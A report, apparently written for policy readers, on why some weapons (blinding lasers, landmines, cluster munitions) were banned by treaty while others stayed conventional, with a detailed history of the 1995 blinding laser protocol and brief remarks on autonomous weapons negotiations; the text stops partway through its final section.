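# Why some weapons were banned as exceptional while others stayed conventional, and what this implies for AI

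## What it means to ban a weapon, and what happened to these five

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how armies may fight. It allows armies to own most weapons, including rifles, artillery and bombs, and forbids only certain uses of them, such as shelling a hospital. In this report, an exceptional weapon is one of the few that states have specifically banned by treaty or regard with such revulsion that using it damages a government's reputation whatever the target. A conventional weapon is one that armies treat as an ordinary tool of war, lawful unless misused. Treaty lawyers also use "conventional" more broadly, for any weapon that is not nuclear, chemical or biological, and in that sense even a banned landmine is conventional.

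This report examines five weapons. Blinding lasers destroy eyesight. Anti-personnel landmines explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter many small bombs over an area. Incendiary weapons, such as napalm, set fire to things and people. Armed drones are aircraft that carry missiles or bombs and have no pilot on board. States banned the first three by treaty, only restricted incendiary weapons, and never wrote a treaty for armed drones. States now face the same choice over military uses of artificial intelligence, many of which governments present as improvements to tools that armies already have.

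### Two principles that cover every weapon

The law of war regulates weapons through general principles and through rules about particular weapons. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, describes the principles as a kind of standing consent. They apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented, without states having to agree again.

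The principle of unnecessary suffering forbids injury to combatants beyond what a military purpose requires. Putting an enemy soldier out of action is a legitimate purpose, so a weapon can cause terrible wounds and still comply. The principle goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up small exploding bullets and condemned arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men". Hardly any government disputes the principle, but governments have never agreed on how to measure unnecessary suffering.

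Part of the trouble is that the rule against unnecessary suffering has been worded in two ways. A declaration drafted in Brussels in 1874 condemned weapons "calculated to cause" such suffering, which makes the designer's intention the test. The English text of the 1899 Hague rules had "of a nature to cause", which refers to what the weapon actually does to people. The 1907 English text went back to "calculated", though the official French had not changed. In 1977 states returned to "of a nature to cause" in Additional Protocol I, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims.

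In 1997 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as a guardian of the law of war, tried to replace the argument with medical data. As Watts recounts, its project drew on a large database of war wounds and proposed four criteria, any one of which would be enough to condemn a weapon:

- it foreseeably causes a specific disease, an abnormal physical or mental state, a permanent disability or a disfigurement;
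- it kills more than 25% of its victims in the field, or more than 5% in hospital;
- it causes wounds of the gravest grade on the Red Cross scale;
- it causes effects for which there is no well-recognised and proven treatment.

States objected to the data and to judging weapons by effects alone. The data came from ICRC hospitals, where most patients were civilians who had not received the first aid that soldiers get from their own medics, so the death rates might reflect the lack of first aid as much as the weapon. By 2001 the ICRC had dropped the project. The same disagreement affected the statute of the International Criminal Court, which makes it a crime to use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but only if the weapons are listed in an annex. When Watts wrote, states had not produced the annex. The few weapons that states do agree on are poison, barbed weapons, and fragments that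 X-rays cannot detect.

Distinction, which Watts calls discrimination, is the duty to direct attacks at combatants and military objects, not at civilians. In the early 1970s experts disagreed about whether it could make a weapon itself unlawful or only a way of using one. Additional Protocol I adopted the wider reading. A weapon is unlawful if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. British and Canadian military manuals give crude missiles such as the German V-1 and the Scud as examples. Germs also fail this test because they multiply and spread.

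This test is easy to pass, though, because a weapon only has to be one that its user can aim, no matter how often armies aim it badly. One respected commentary on the protocol says landmines fail only when soldiers lay them "without customary precautions", so on that reading the mine itself is lawful. The International Court of Justice held that the principles apply to nuclear weapons, but it could not conclude that even these are illegal in themselves.

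So a government that wants a weapon can usually argue that the principles allow it. Because opponents have no agreed measure to prove otherwise, they need a rule that bans the weapon by name. Sweden, for example, had long sought an explicit ban on blinding lasers, even though it held that using lasers to blind soldiers permanently already breached the principle of unnecessary suffering. It stated this view in a declaration recorded in the United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, the treaty's official status list.

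### The legal review of new weapons

States apply the principles mainly by reviewing their own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In practice, military lawyers examine a weapon's design before the armed forces buy it. The United States, which never ratified the protocol, conducts such reviews under its own regulations.

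A reviewer has to ask whether a treaty that binds the state forbids the weapon, whether it causes suffering beyond its military purpose, and whether its user can aim it and contain its effects. A guided missile fired from an unmanned aircraft passes because no treaty names it, it wounds as other missiles do, and its operator can aim it. The review can stop a clearly unlawful design and may lead to changes in a doubtful one, but it compares a weapon only with existing law. It was never meant to settle whether states should make new law. The state that wants the weapon also judges whether it is lawful, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the result.

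### Kinds of restriction

People use the word "ban" loosely. Zagel, in *Researching the International Weapons Law*, describes restrictions ranging from complete bans to limits on production, stockpiling, use or trade. These restrictions require governments to give up very different things.

A ban on use forbids an army to fire a weapon but lets it keep the weapon. A ban on possession forbids making or keeping it, and a ban on transfer forbids giving it to anyone else. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty imposes all three. The blinding laser protocol is narrower. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that it prohibits use and transfer but not development or stockpiling, and that it doesn't require parties to disclose what they hold.

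Other rules limit how an army may use a weapon that it lawfully owns. The incendiary weapons protocol forbids an air force to drop firebombs on a barracks in the middle of a town, but not on troops in open country. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, calls these rules operational limits and distinguishes them from structural limits on developing, deploying or accumulating weapons. A single crate in a warehouse can be enough to prove a breach of a ban on possession, but proving a breach of an operational limit requires knowing what the target was, who lived around it and often what the commander knew at the time.

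Export controls are an even weaker judgment on a weapon, because they allow sales on conditions. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, rifles remain ordinary weapons, but exporting states must consider how a buyer may misuse arms, including for gender-based violence, before approving a sale. Solmirano (2026), in *Status of Participation*, counted 118 parties to the treaty in late August 2026.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

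Two of the five outcomes came from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions also went through it before moving elsewhere. States adopted the CCW in Geneva in October 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983. Its full title refers to weapons that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects", which restates the principles of unnecessary suffering and distinction. The idea was to turn these two principles into definite rules, one kind of weapon at a time.

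The convention itself bans nothing. It is a framework, with a separate protocol for each subject:

- Protocol I: fragments that X-rays cannot detect
- Protocol II: mines and booby-traps, which states tightened in 1996
- Protocol III: incendiary weapons
- Protocol IV: blinding lasers
- Protocol V: unexploded munitions left behind after a war

A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols and may refuse the rest, so membership alone is a poor guide to a state's obligations. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) updated in March 2025, lists 128 parties. Of these, 121 accept the protocol on fragments, 117 the one on incendiary weapons and 111 the one on blinding lasers. Iran, North Korea and Syria are outside the CCW, and Egypt signed it in 1981 but never ratified it.

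A conference of the parties first adopts the text of a new protocol, and each state then decides whether to accept it. A conference adopted the laser protocol in October 1995, and twenty states had to accept it before it could enter into force. Hungary became the twentieth in early 1998, and the protocol entered into force six months later.

At the conference stage the parties follow the consensus rule, under which a decision fails if any one state objects. This happened again in November 2026. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia kept the parties from opening negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots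 had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The conference instead gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text, and postponed the decision on whether the text will be binding.

The consensus rule lets a reluctant state block willing states from adopting a new restriction among themselves, at least inside the CCW. The reluctant state can demand a weaker text in exchange for its agreement and then decline to join, or join decades later. The usual defence of consensus is that the large military powers support whatever survives the process. The laser protocol supports this defence, since all five permanent members of the UN Security Council have accepted it. Some of them have still not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which states negotiated outside the CCW.

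### The five outcomes

The table names the most important absentees, not all of them.

| Weapon | Instrument and year | What it forbids | Who stayed out | Before or after wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | CCW Protocol IV, 1995 | Use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind permanently | South Korea, among CCW members; Iran, North Korea and Syria, which are outside the CCW | Before |
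| Anti-personnel landmines | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | United States, Russia, China | After |
| Cluster munitions | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer of munitions that fit the treaty's definition | United States, Russia, China | After |
| Incendiary weapons | CCW Protocol III, 1980 | Air-delivered attacks on military targets within concentrations of civilians; attacks there by other means, unless the target is clearly separate and the attacker takes precautions | Israel, South Korea, Türkiye; the United States joined in 2009 with a reservation | After |
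| Armed drones | No treaty of their own | Nothing specific; the general law of war applies | No treaty to join | Wide use, and still no rule |

The laser protocol differs from the others in the last column. Project Ploughshares describes it as a ban on a weapon not yet used in war, which makes it a major exception to the pattern of states banning a weapon only after a war has shown what it does. That description may be slightly overstated, since FAS lists reports of earlier injuries, including more than 4,000 Iranian soldiers hurt by Iraqi laser systems in the 1980s. It is safer to say that the ban came before the weapon was widely used.

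### What counts as success

People may call a weapons treaty a success because states adopted it, because many states joined it, or because armies behave differently. Campaigners and diplomats switch easily between these meanings, and the five cases did not succeed equally on each measure.

States can join a weapons treaty long after its adoption, and can join with reservations that limit what they accept. States adopted the incendiary weapons protocol in 1980, but the United States accepted it only in January 2009. The UN's official record of who accepted what, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, contains a reservation in which the United States keeps the right to use incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians where it judges that they would do less harm than the alternatives. Belgium objected that this could leave the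 protocol without any useful effect, but a count of parties treats the two countries the same.

Among these weapons, landmines show the clearest gap between treaty membership and behaviour. The Mine Ban Treaty had 162 parties in mid-2026, even after five European states had left, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). Yet Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the research project that tracks the treaty, records extensive mine use by Russia and Myanmar, which never joined. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025. The number of parties therefore does not measure how safe people are from mines, though the casualties and continued use do not prove that the treaty failed, because we do not know how many mines armies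 would have laid without it.

A ban may also influence states that refuse to join, though this influence can lapse and doesn't show in the treaty's membership. The United States has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for a time it limited its own use of mines. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that in December 2025 the defence secretary ordered a new policy that would permit wider use.

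Compliance is also hard to interpret. If no army ever fields a blinding laser, the reason could equally be that the protocol restrained governments or that they never much wanted the weapon.

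## How a weapon comes to be seen as exceptional

In 1974 the American analyst Michael Krepon published "Weapons Potentially Inhumane", an article on cluster bombs, in *Foreign Affairs*. States banned cluster munitions 34 years later. Designs had changed by then, but some bomblets still failed to explode on landing and went off when somebody touched them. One reason for the delay, according to *Changing history*, a study of how arms control has developed, is that by the 1970s the two superpowers led arms control and used it mainly to manage the risk of nuclear war, so complaints about injured villagers had no obvious place in it.

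The end of the Cold War made it easier to raise such complaints, but that alone can't explain why some weapons were banned and others weren't. Political scientists who study the question outline a process of persuasion in which someone describes a harm, ties it to something governments already condemn, wins over an influential organisation, and then makes it politically damaging to defend the weapon.

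### Describing the harm

Framing means describing an issue so that certain features and judgments stand out. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink made the idea central to the study of international campaigns in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). They found that activists did best with issues involving bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short causal chain linked the injury to someone responsible.

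A military engineer may describe a minefield as a barrier that protects an outnumbered unit, and judge it by how long it delays an attack. A surgeon may describe the same minefield in terms of the farmers who lose their legs in it after the war. Both descriptions are accurate, but diplomats who start from the engineer's will ask about tactics and substitutes, while those who start from the surgeon's will ask how many people have been hurt and who will clear the ground.

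Campaigners also choose which victims to show. Petrova (2018) notes in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* that women and children made up about 30 to 40% of landmine victims by the estimates of the time. Campaigners always emphasised these victims and occasionally claimed that they made up 90%. Campaigners may also have inflated the total number of casualties. The harm was still real, but this is a reason to be careful with campaign figures.

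Vivid harm alone does not make people see a weapon as exceptional. Rifles have killed and maimed far more people than blinding lasers have, yet no government proposes to ban rifles.

### Grafting a new rule onto an old one

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), an article on the landmine campaign, the political scientist Richard Price used "grafting" to describe how campaigners attach a new prohibition to an established one. They argue that a principle the government already accepts also covers this weapon, so that a refusal looks inconsistent. Opponents of mines compared them to chemical weapons. They also argued that mines violate the duty to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, because either can set one off.

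Campaigners have some choice about which established rule to use. According to Petrova, the rule against unnecessary suffering shaped the weapons talks of the 1970s and some of the Red Cross's early work on mines in the 1990s. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines mostly left that rule aside, because it protects soldiers and the campaign was about civilians. The campaign relied instead on distinction and on proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage. This also avoided the old dispute over how to measure soldiers' suffering.

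Grafting a new rule onto an old one means that the new rule inherits the old one's limits. If the objection to a weapon is that it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, a manufacturer can answer with a version that distinguishes better. That version would not answer an objection to permanent blindness itself.

### Gatekeepers

Most harmful weapons never become the subject of a campaign. Charli Carpenter attributes this to gatekeepers, a few central organisations whose choices other activist groups follow. She names the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch as the gatekeepers in disarmament. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) summarises her finding that others join quickly once one or two gatekeepers commit, and that a new issue tends to stall without them.

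Carpenter's own example, in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, is the campaign against autonomous weapons. Activists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had been raising concern since 2004, but established groups almost entirely ignored their calls for a ban. According to Duck of Minerva's *Networks in Arms*, Article 36, a small group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews, was the first international non-governmental organisation (NGO) to call officially for a ban. Membership grew quickly after Human Rights Watch, a larger organisation, published a report calling for one in 2012. Within a month nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee, and by the middle of May 2013 the campaign had 29 member organisations.

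Carpenter also asks why campaigners chose a weapon that did not yet exist over two existing ones, depleted uranium munitions and armed drones. Neither of these got a ban campaign of this size, although armour-piercing depleted uranium munitions had drawn complaints about the health of thousands of people in war zones and armed drones already worried the public.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think the gatekeepers are less powerful than this suggests. They studied six disarmament campaigns by mapping links between organisations' websites, interviewing campaigners and following their careers. A small group of professionals kept reappearing on steering committees while moving from one employer to another. They favoured issues that suited their expertise, and started new campaigns when an earlier one had freed up their time or when they wanted to claim an issue before a rival did. In 2013 autonomous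 weapons looked like a poor target by the usual standards, because there were no victims to photograph, no simple message and no government willing to lead. Some respected humanitarians also thought robots might spare civilians.

The two explanations are compatible, since experienced professionals may be the ones who persuade a gatekeeper to act. In either case, the weapons that attract campaigns are not necessarily those that do the most harm.

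### Raising the cost of defending the weapon

With an ordinary weapon, critics have to show that an army misused it. Campaigners try to reverse the burden, so that the army has to justify owning the weapon at all. The army then cannot defend the weapon just by saying it is useful, because nearly every weapon is useful to somebody. In Price's words, "the ordinary criteria of mere utility will just not do". The army has to show that nothing else could do the job, and that the job matters more than the harm the weapon does.

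Campaigners relied partly on soldiers' testimony to challenge the military case for mines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of how well mines had worked in past wars, and the same year retired American commanders signed an open letter about mines to President Clinton in the *New York Times*. Human Rights Watch later quoted a review of the 2003 Iraq war by the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division, which had called cluster munitions "losers" and "a Cold War relic" because so many bomblets failed to explode. Defence ministries find it harder to dismiss their own or their allies' officers on tactics than to dismiss a charity.

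If this works, the weapon acquires a stigma, meaning that having or using it damages a state's reputation even if the state never joined a ban.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

The taboos on chemical and nuclear weapons are older than these campaigns and developed separately. *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (Price, 1997) traces the first. Soldiers and clergy have denounced many new weapons as cruel, including firearms, but armies have usually adopted them anyway. The denunciation of gas lasted. At the Hague in 1899, states renounced shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas before any army had a useful one, and they could base the new rule on the long-standing ban on poison. Armies then used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. But because gas was already seen as a separate category of weapon, its use looked like the breach of a rule, and states renewed the prohibition in the Geneva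 Protocol of 1925.

Price argues that poor performance cannot explain why gas stayed outside the ordinary arsenal, because armies have never refused a new weapon merely for being less than decisive. This is a good reply to the common objection that armies gave up gas simply because it didn't work very well, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that armies find it easier to obey a rule about a weapon they can do without.

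Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) describes how the Eisenhower administration tried in the 1950s to have nuclear weapons accepted as conventional. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear weapons and others, and Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets just as one would use a bullet. The administration failed to persuade allies or the public. Tannenwald argues that deterrence cannot fully explain American restraint, because the United States also held back against countries that had no nuclear weapons, including North Vietnam and Iraq. Fear of escalation or of setting a precedent may explain some of that restraint, but it is hard to separate such fears from moral revulsion in officials' recorded statements.

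Tannenwald also pointed out that putting nuclear weapons in a class of their own has the side effect of making other very destructive weapons look acceptable by comparison. Neil Cooper, a British scholar of the arms trade, makes a similar effect central to his account of weapons bans.

### Securitization

Cooper's argument depends on securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars known as the Copenhagen School developed in the 1990s. Securitization begins when a speaker, usually someone with authority, claims that something valuable faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue becomes a matter of security, and the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The thing under threat is called the "referent object", and traditionally it is the state. In desecuritization, an issue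 returns to ordinary debate or ordinary business.

In the original theory, an issue tends to be either inside the realm of security or outside it. Abrahamsen argued in *Blair's Africa* that the British government under Tony Blair was instead gradually shifting its dealings with Africa from a category of development and humanitarianism towards one of risk, fear and threat, with no single moment of emergency. Cooper took the idea of a continuum from her, and the view that securitization can be good or bad depending on its consequences from Rita Floyd, another theorist.

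### Cooper's account: condemning a few weapons helps the rest

Cooper (2011), in *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization*, rejects the usual account of the landmine and cluster munition bans, in which ordinary citizens forced humanitarian concerns on reluctant defence ministries. He places weapons along a continuum, from those that governments sell and promote much like other exports to pariah weapons, which people regard as a threat in themselves. Campaigners moved mines, cluster munitions and small arms towards the pariah end. Over the same period, Cooper argues, major conventional weapons and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, moved towards the ordinary end. Governments increasingly treated the trade in combat aircraft and missiles as normal commerce while the public worried more about mines, and Cooper thinks this weakened the regulation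 of the arms trade.

Cooper connects the two movements through the language that both sides used. After the Cold War, Western governments justified military interventions as humanitarian and their advanced weapons as precise, as in NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. Guided missiles fit that description, but mines and unexploded bomblets do not, because they kill at random and long afterwards. Cooper holds that the campaigns succeeded because their case was consistent with this language. A minister could condemn mines, approve the sale of guided bombs, and defend both decisions as protecting civilians. Manufacturers understood the appeal as well. In 2003, American newspapers reported on a "civilian friendly" cluster bomb and on the efforts of its maker, Textron, to build a more humane one.

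Cooper also places the recent bans in a long history of weapons being treated as pariahs when it suited the powerful. In 1139 a church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use* attributes this to the severe injuries crossbows caused, but the weapon also allowed a common soldier to kill an armoured knight, and the council did not protect non-Christians from it. Cooper's *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade* (2018) extends the argument to the Brussels Act of 1890, an agreement against the slave trade in which the colonial powers restricted imports of modern firearms into a large part of Africa. European armies kept the same rifles, and their governments had both humanitarian and imperial reasons for keeping them from Africans.

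In *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*, Stavrianakis (2018) reports that Cooper wants campaigners to contest militarism as a whole instead of seeking victories that depend on the military's own language. Stavrianakis goes further and calls human security, the idea that policy should protect individuals and not only states, a form of militarism itself. She argues that it barely addresses global military spending or arms sales among Western countries. Her main case is the Arms Trade Treaty. Britain is a party to the treaty but still exported weapons to Saudi Arabia and its partners for the war in Yemen.

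### Petrova's reply: campaigners held states to their own principles

Petrova agrees that campaigners securitized particular weapons and did not fundamentally challenge the laws of war. But she thinks Cooper and other critics miss how the campaigns affected the states that owned the weapons.

She calls this immanent critique, a method from the tradition of Hegel and Marx. The critic judges an institution by its own justification for its conduct, rather than by an outside standard, and uses the gap between that justification and the results to demand change. Governments said they respected distinction and proportionality and that their weapons were accurate. Campaigners went to the places where the weapons had landed, counted the duds and the casualties, and asked how the claim could be true. In 2005 the British group Landmine Action published a report on what the British government had done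 to understand the effects of its cluster munitions, since a government that has not examined the harm can hardly claim it is proportionate.

This also changed who took part in the decision. Commanders and arms control diplomats had previously settled such questions among themselves. Campaigners drew them into a public argument, where journalists and members of parliament could test claims of military necessity. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the campaigns desecuritized the use of force by states, securitized certain weapons, and made human beings the referent object, meaning the thing to be protected.

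Cooper sees campaigners as borrowing the language of the powerful, but Petrova thinks they turn it against the powerful. She also rejects the realist view that states only ban weapons that are already useless. In 2005 Britain submitted a paper to the CCW on the military utility of cluster munitions, and a French general, speaking for the defence ministry at a French Senate colloquium, argued that giving them up would greatly reduce France's capacity to defend itself on land. Both countries joined the ban three years later. Petrova concludes that the treaties also restrained American policy and undermined its legitimacy, although the United States joined neither.

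### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that campaigners would argue in terms of existing law, so such arguments in the record can't show which account is right. The accounts differ on what powerful states lost through the bans and on what happened to weapons that were never banned.

Procurement plans and budgets from before the campaigns began would be the best evidence of how much armies gave up by accepting the bans. If they were already retiring the weapon, they gave up little, which would support Cooper's account. If they had paid for new stocks and meant to keep them, they lost something they wanted, which would support Petrova's. The British and French statements favour Petrova, though officials in a negotiation have reason to exaggerate what they are giving up. American resistance to both treaties also favours her. Cooper could answer that a ban may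 make Western warfare in general look more respectable even without an American signature, but if resistance and support both count as confirmation, the theory becomes difficult to test.

Cooper's account implies that governments which joined the bans later approved sales of other weapons more easily, and that their officials cited the bans to defend those sales. Looser export controls after the 1990s would not be enough to show this, because arms companies had lost orders at home when the Cold War ended and wanted export markets with or without a landmine treaty. A fair test would compare export licensing before and after the bans, in both states that joined and states that didn't. The nearest existing evidence is Stavrianakis's earlier article *Legitimizing liberal militarism*, which describes how American and British officials defended their arms exports as moral and responsible during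 the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations. But that treaty bans no particular weapon, so the article doesn't show that condemning mines made exports easier to defend in humanitarian terms.

Many of the same organisations went on to campaign against nuclear weapons and against the use of explosive weapons in towns. This doesn't fit Cooper's account very well, because campaigners who could act only where powerful states were content to let them should have kept to weapons of little value. The results of the campaigns fit it better, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

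Recent departures from the bans are better evidence about the strength of the stigma than about either theory. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence* notes that Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. Policy Exchange's *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions* reports that Finland's defence minister cited the growing threat from Russia when he said in December 2024 that the country might leave the landmine treaty, and that former senior officers had signed a public petition on the question. These governments had accepted the humanitarian case against the weapons for years, but military need became a respectable argument again once they felt threatened.

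## Banning a weapon for the injury it causes: blinding lasers

Opponents of blinding lasers had a harder case to make than opponents of landmines, who could point to injured farmers and children. Soldiers aim lasers, and most of the victims would be other soldiers, so opponents had to persuade governments that some injuries are unacceptable even for an enemy who may lawfully be killed. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, the Red Cross lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls that officials readily agreed to protect civilians, but that many struggled with the idea of any limit on what an army may do to soldiers in battle.

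### How a laser injures the eye

The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back, making the beam about 100,000 times more intense. A beam too weak to destroy a camera can therefore burn the retina, and a very short pulse can burst blood vessels and fill the eye with blood. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), no treatment reverses the damage. A burn near the edge of the retina may have little effect on sight, but one at the centre can leave a person unable to read.

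The danger depends largely on wavelength. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) puts the hazardous range at roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometres, which covers visible light and the nearest part of the infrared. Light in this range passes through the front of the eye to the retina, while other wavelengths mostly injure the surface. Blinking is too slow to protect the eye, and binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more light. Goggles can block a wavelength known in advance, but a laser can change wavelengths. Doswald-Beck estimates that the lasers designed to attack sensors in the early 1990s could permanently blind a naked eye at several hundred metres or even a kilometre, and an eye behind optics at several kilometres.

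Armies already used lasers every day. Range finders, which time the return of a laser pulse to measure distance, came into service in the 1960s. Target designators shine a laser on a target so that a missile can home in on it. Many of these devices, including the range finder on the American Abrams tank, work at 1,064 nanometres, well inside the range of wavelengths hazardous to the eye. In one accident, a 19-year-old German watching an American tank on manoeuvres from 25 metres away saw a red flash and suffered damage to both eyes. No government proposed to give up these devices, and Human Rights Watch thought they helped armies avoid hitting civilians.

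Lasers for attacking enemy sensors were the difficult case. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) explains that their effect depends on what the enemy is looking through. An infrared camera shows its user a picture on a screen, so the laser overloads the camera and never reaches the eye. Binoculars and simple gun sights have no screen, so the beam passes through them into the eye without damaging the glass. An army could therefore call a weapon "anti-sensor" and still expect it to blind people.

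### From "future weapons" to a draft treaty

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). Government experts discussed lasers at Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976, but grouped them with "future weapons". They had so little information that some doubted anyone would build a laser weapon soon. A few states raised the subject again while drafting the CCW between 1978 and 1980, but dropped it for lack of support.

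Sweden tried again in 1986, this time with Switzerland, at an international conference of the Red Cross. Their draft resolution would have treated the use of lasers against people as a breach of existing law. A few states interested in such weapons opposed it, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons.

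The Red Cross then began searching military journals for signs that armies wanted such weapons. It found enough to call four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The first surveyed the problem, the second studied the technology and the medicine, and the third compared blindness with other war injuries. The Red Cross had hardly any victims to show, so it assembled medical and technical evidence instead. At the last meeting, in April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries took part in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding soldiers with lasers, but the great majority wanted a specific rule and suggested a new protocol to the CCW.

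A ban still had to be negotiated at a conference. France asked for one in 1993 to tighten the CCW's rules on landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure left room on the agenda for anything else. In 1994 the Red Cross published a brochure titled *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with soldiers blinded by gas on the cover. This was an example of what Richard Price calls grafting, because the Red Cross wanted readers who already condemned gas to see lasers as the same kind of weapon. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all, but under the consensus rule a single country could block it.

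### "Better blind than dead"

American officials often defended the lasers by saying that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him. The ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988) reproduces the fullest version of this argument, signed by the US Army's chief lawyer. The memorandum starts from the fact that soldiers may lawfully kill one another. It then argues that lasers are more humane than bullets, shell fragments and mines, which also blind people and, unlike lasers, often kill them. It adds that American disability tables treat blindness as no worse than other permanent disabilities.

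The memorandum also describes a paradox. Everyone accepted that a soldier riding on a tank might lose his sight when an enemy gunner aimed a laser range finder at the tank. A ban would make it illegal to aim a laser at another soldier walking ten metres away, although the law allowed the enemy to shoot either of them.

Critics replied that blinding should be compared with the injuries conventional weapons usually cause, not with death. Peters notes that conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they wound. Human Rights Watch cites studies of particular wars in which 60% of casualties recovered completely and 10% were permanently incapacitated. So a soldier blinded by a laser might otherwise have had a wound that healed. According to the memorandum, distance, weather and power all affect the injury, and not everyone in the beam would go blind. This partly answers the critics,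 but it also weakens the case for the laser as a substitute for a rifle.

The US Army also did not plan to use lasers as a substitute for ordinary weapons. In its 1994 legal review of one laser weapon, the Army said that soldiers would use it only at ranges where the enemy was also exposed to ordinary lawful weapons. A gunner cannot easily see whether a beam has blinded anyone, so he has good reason to shoot as well, and a newly blinded soldier cannot defend himself or take cover. Human Rights Watch also found it odd that officials praised blinding as humane while denying that they had designed the lasers to blind.

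The paradox is harder to answer. Doswald-Beck compares incidental blinding with civilian deaths. An army may not attack civilians, but an attack on a military target that kills some is not always unlawful. The comparison shows that the law can treat intended and incidental harm differently, but not that it already did so for soldiers' eyes, because soldiers, unlike civilians, are lawful targets. Opponents of the weapon needed governments to make a new decision, whatever the old principle implied.

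### The Pentagon changes its mind

Two events in the spring of 1995 made blinding lasers look much less like science fiction. The Chinese company Norinco offered a portable "laser disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in South-East Asia, and claimed in its sales leaflet that it could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. In May, Human Rights Watch identified ten American laser weapon programmes, most of them unknown to the public and to much of Congress. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which was mounted on an M16 rifle and could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet.

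Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans had been pressing the administration since the previous winter. President Clinton told them in February that a laser treaty would distract from the more urgent problem of landmines. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defence Secretary William Perry. Some soldiers had doubts too. Arkin reports that General Anthony Zinni, commanding in Somalia, had refused to let troops use experimental lasers even to dazzle people.

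On 31 August 1995 the Army signed a production contract for the rifle-mounted laser. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. Unenhanced vision means sight without binoculars or similar optics. Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had chosen this wording to protect its own programmes. But on 5 October, while negotiators in Vienna were finishing the treaty, the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser.

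Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage and further Red Cross contacts with prompting the Pentagon's review. She was involved and may overrate the campaign's influence, but the sequence of events supports her account. It also helped that senior officers hardly defended the weapon. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that "whether legal or not", blinding made many people uncomfortable and met no military requirement that anyone could identify. The Pentagon thus gave up the weapon without conceding that its lawyers had been wrong.

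### Banning a method or banning an object

The negotiators could ban either the deliberate blinding of people in war or lasers built to blind. A ban on deliberate blinding would also cover a soldier who uses an ordinary laser range finder to blind someone, but a ban on the weapon is easier for an army to apply because its lawyers can decide whether a device is legal before the army buys it.

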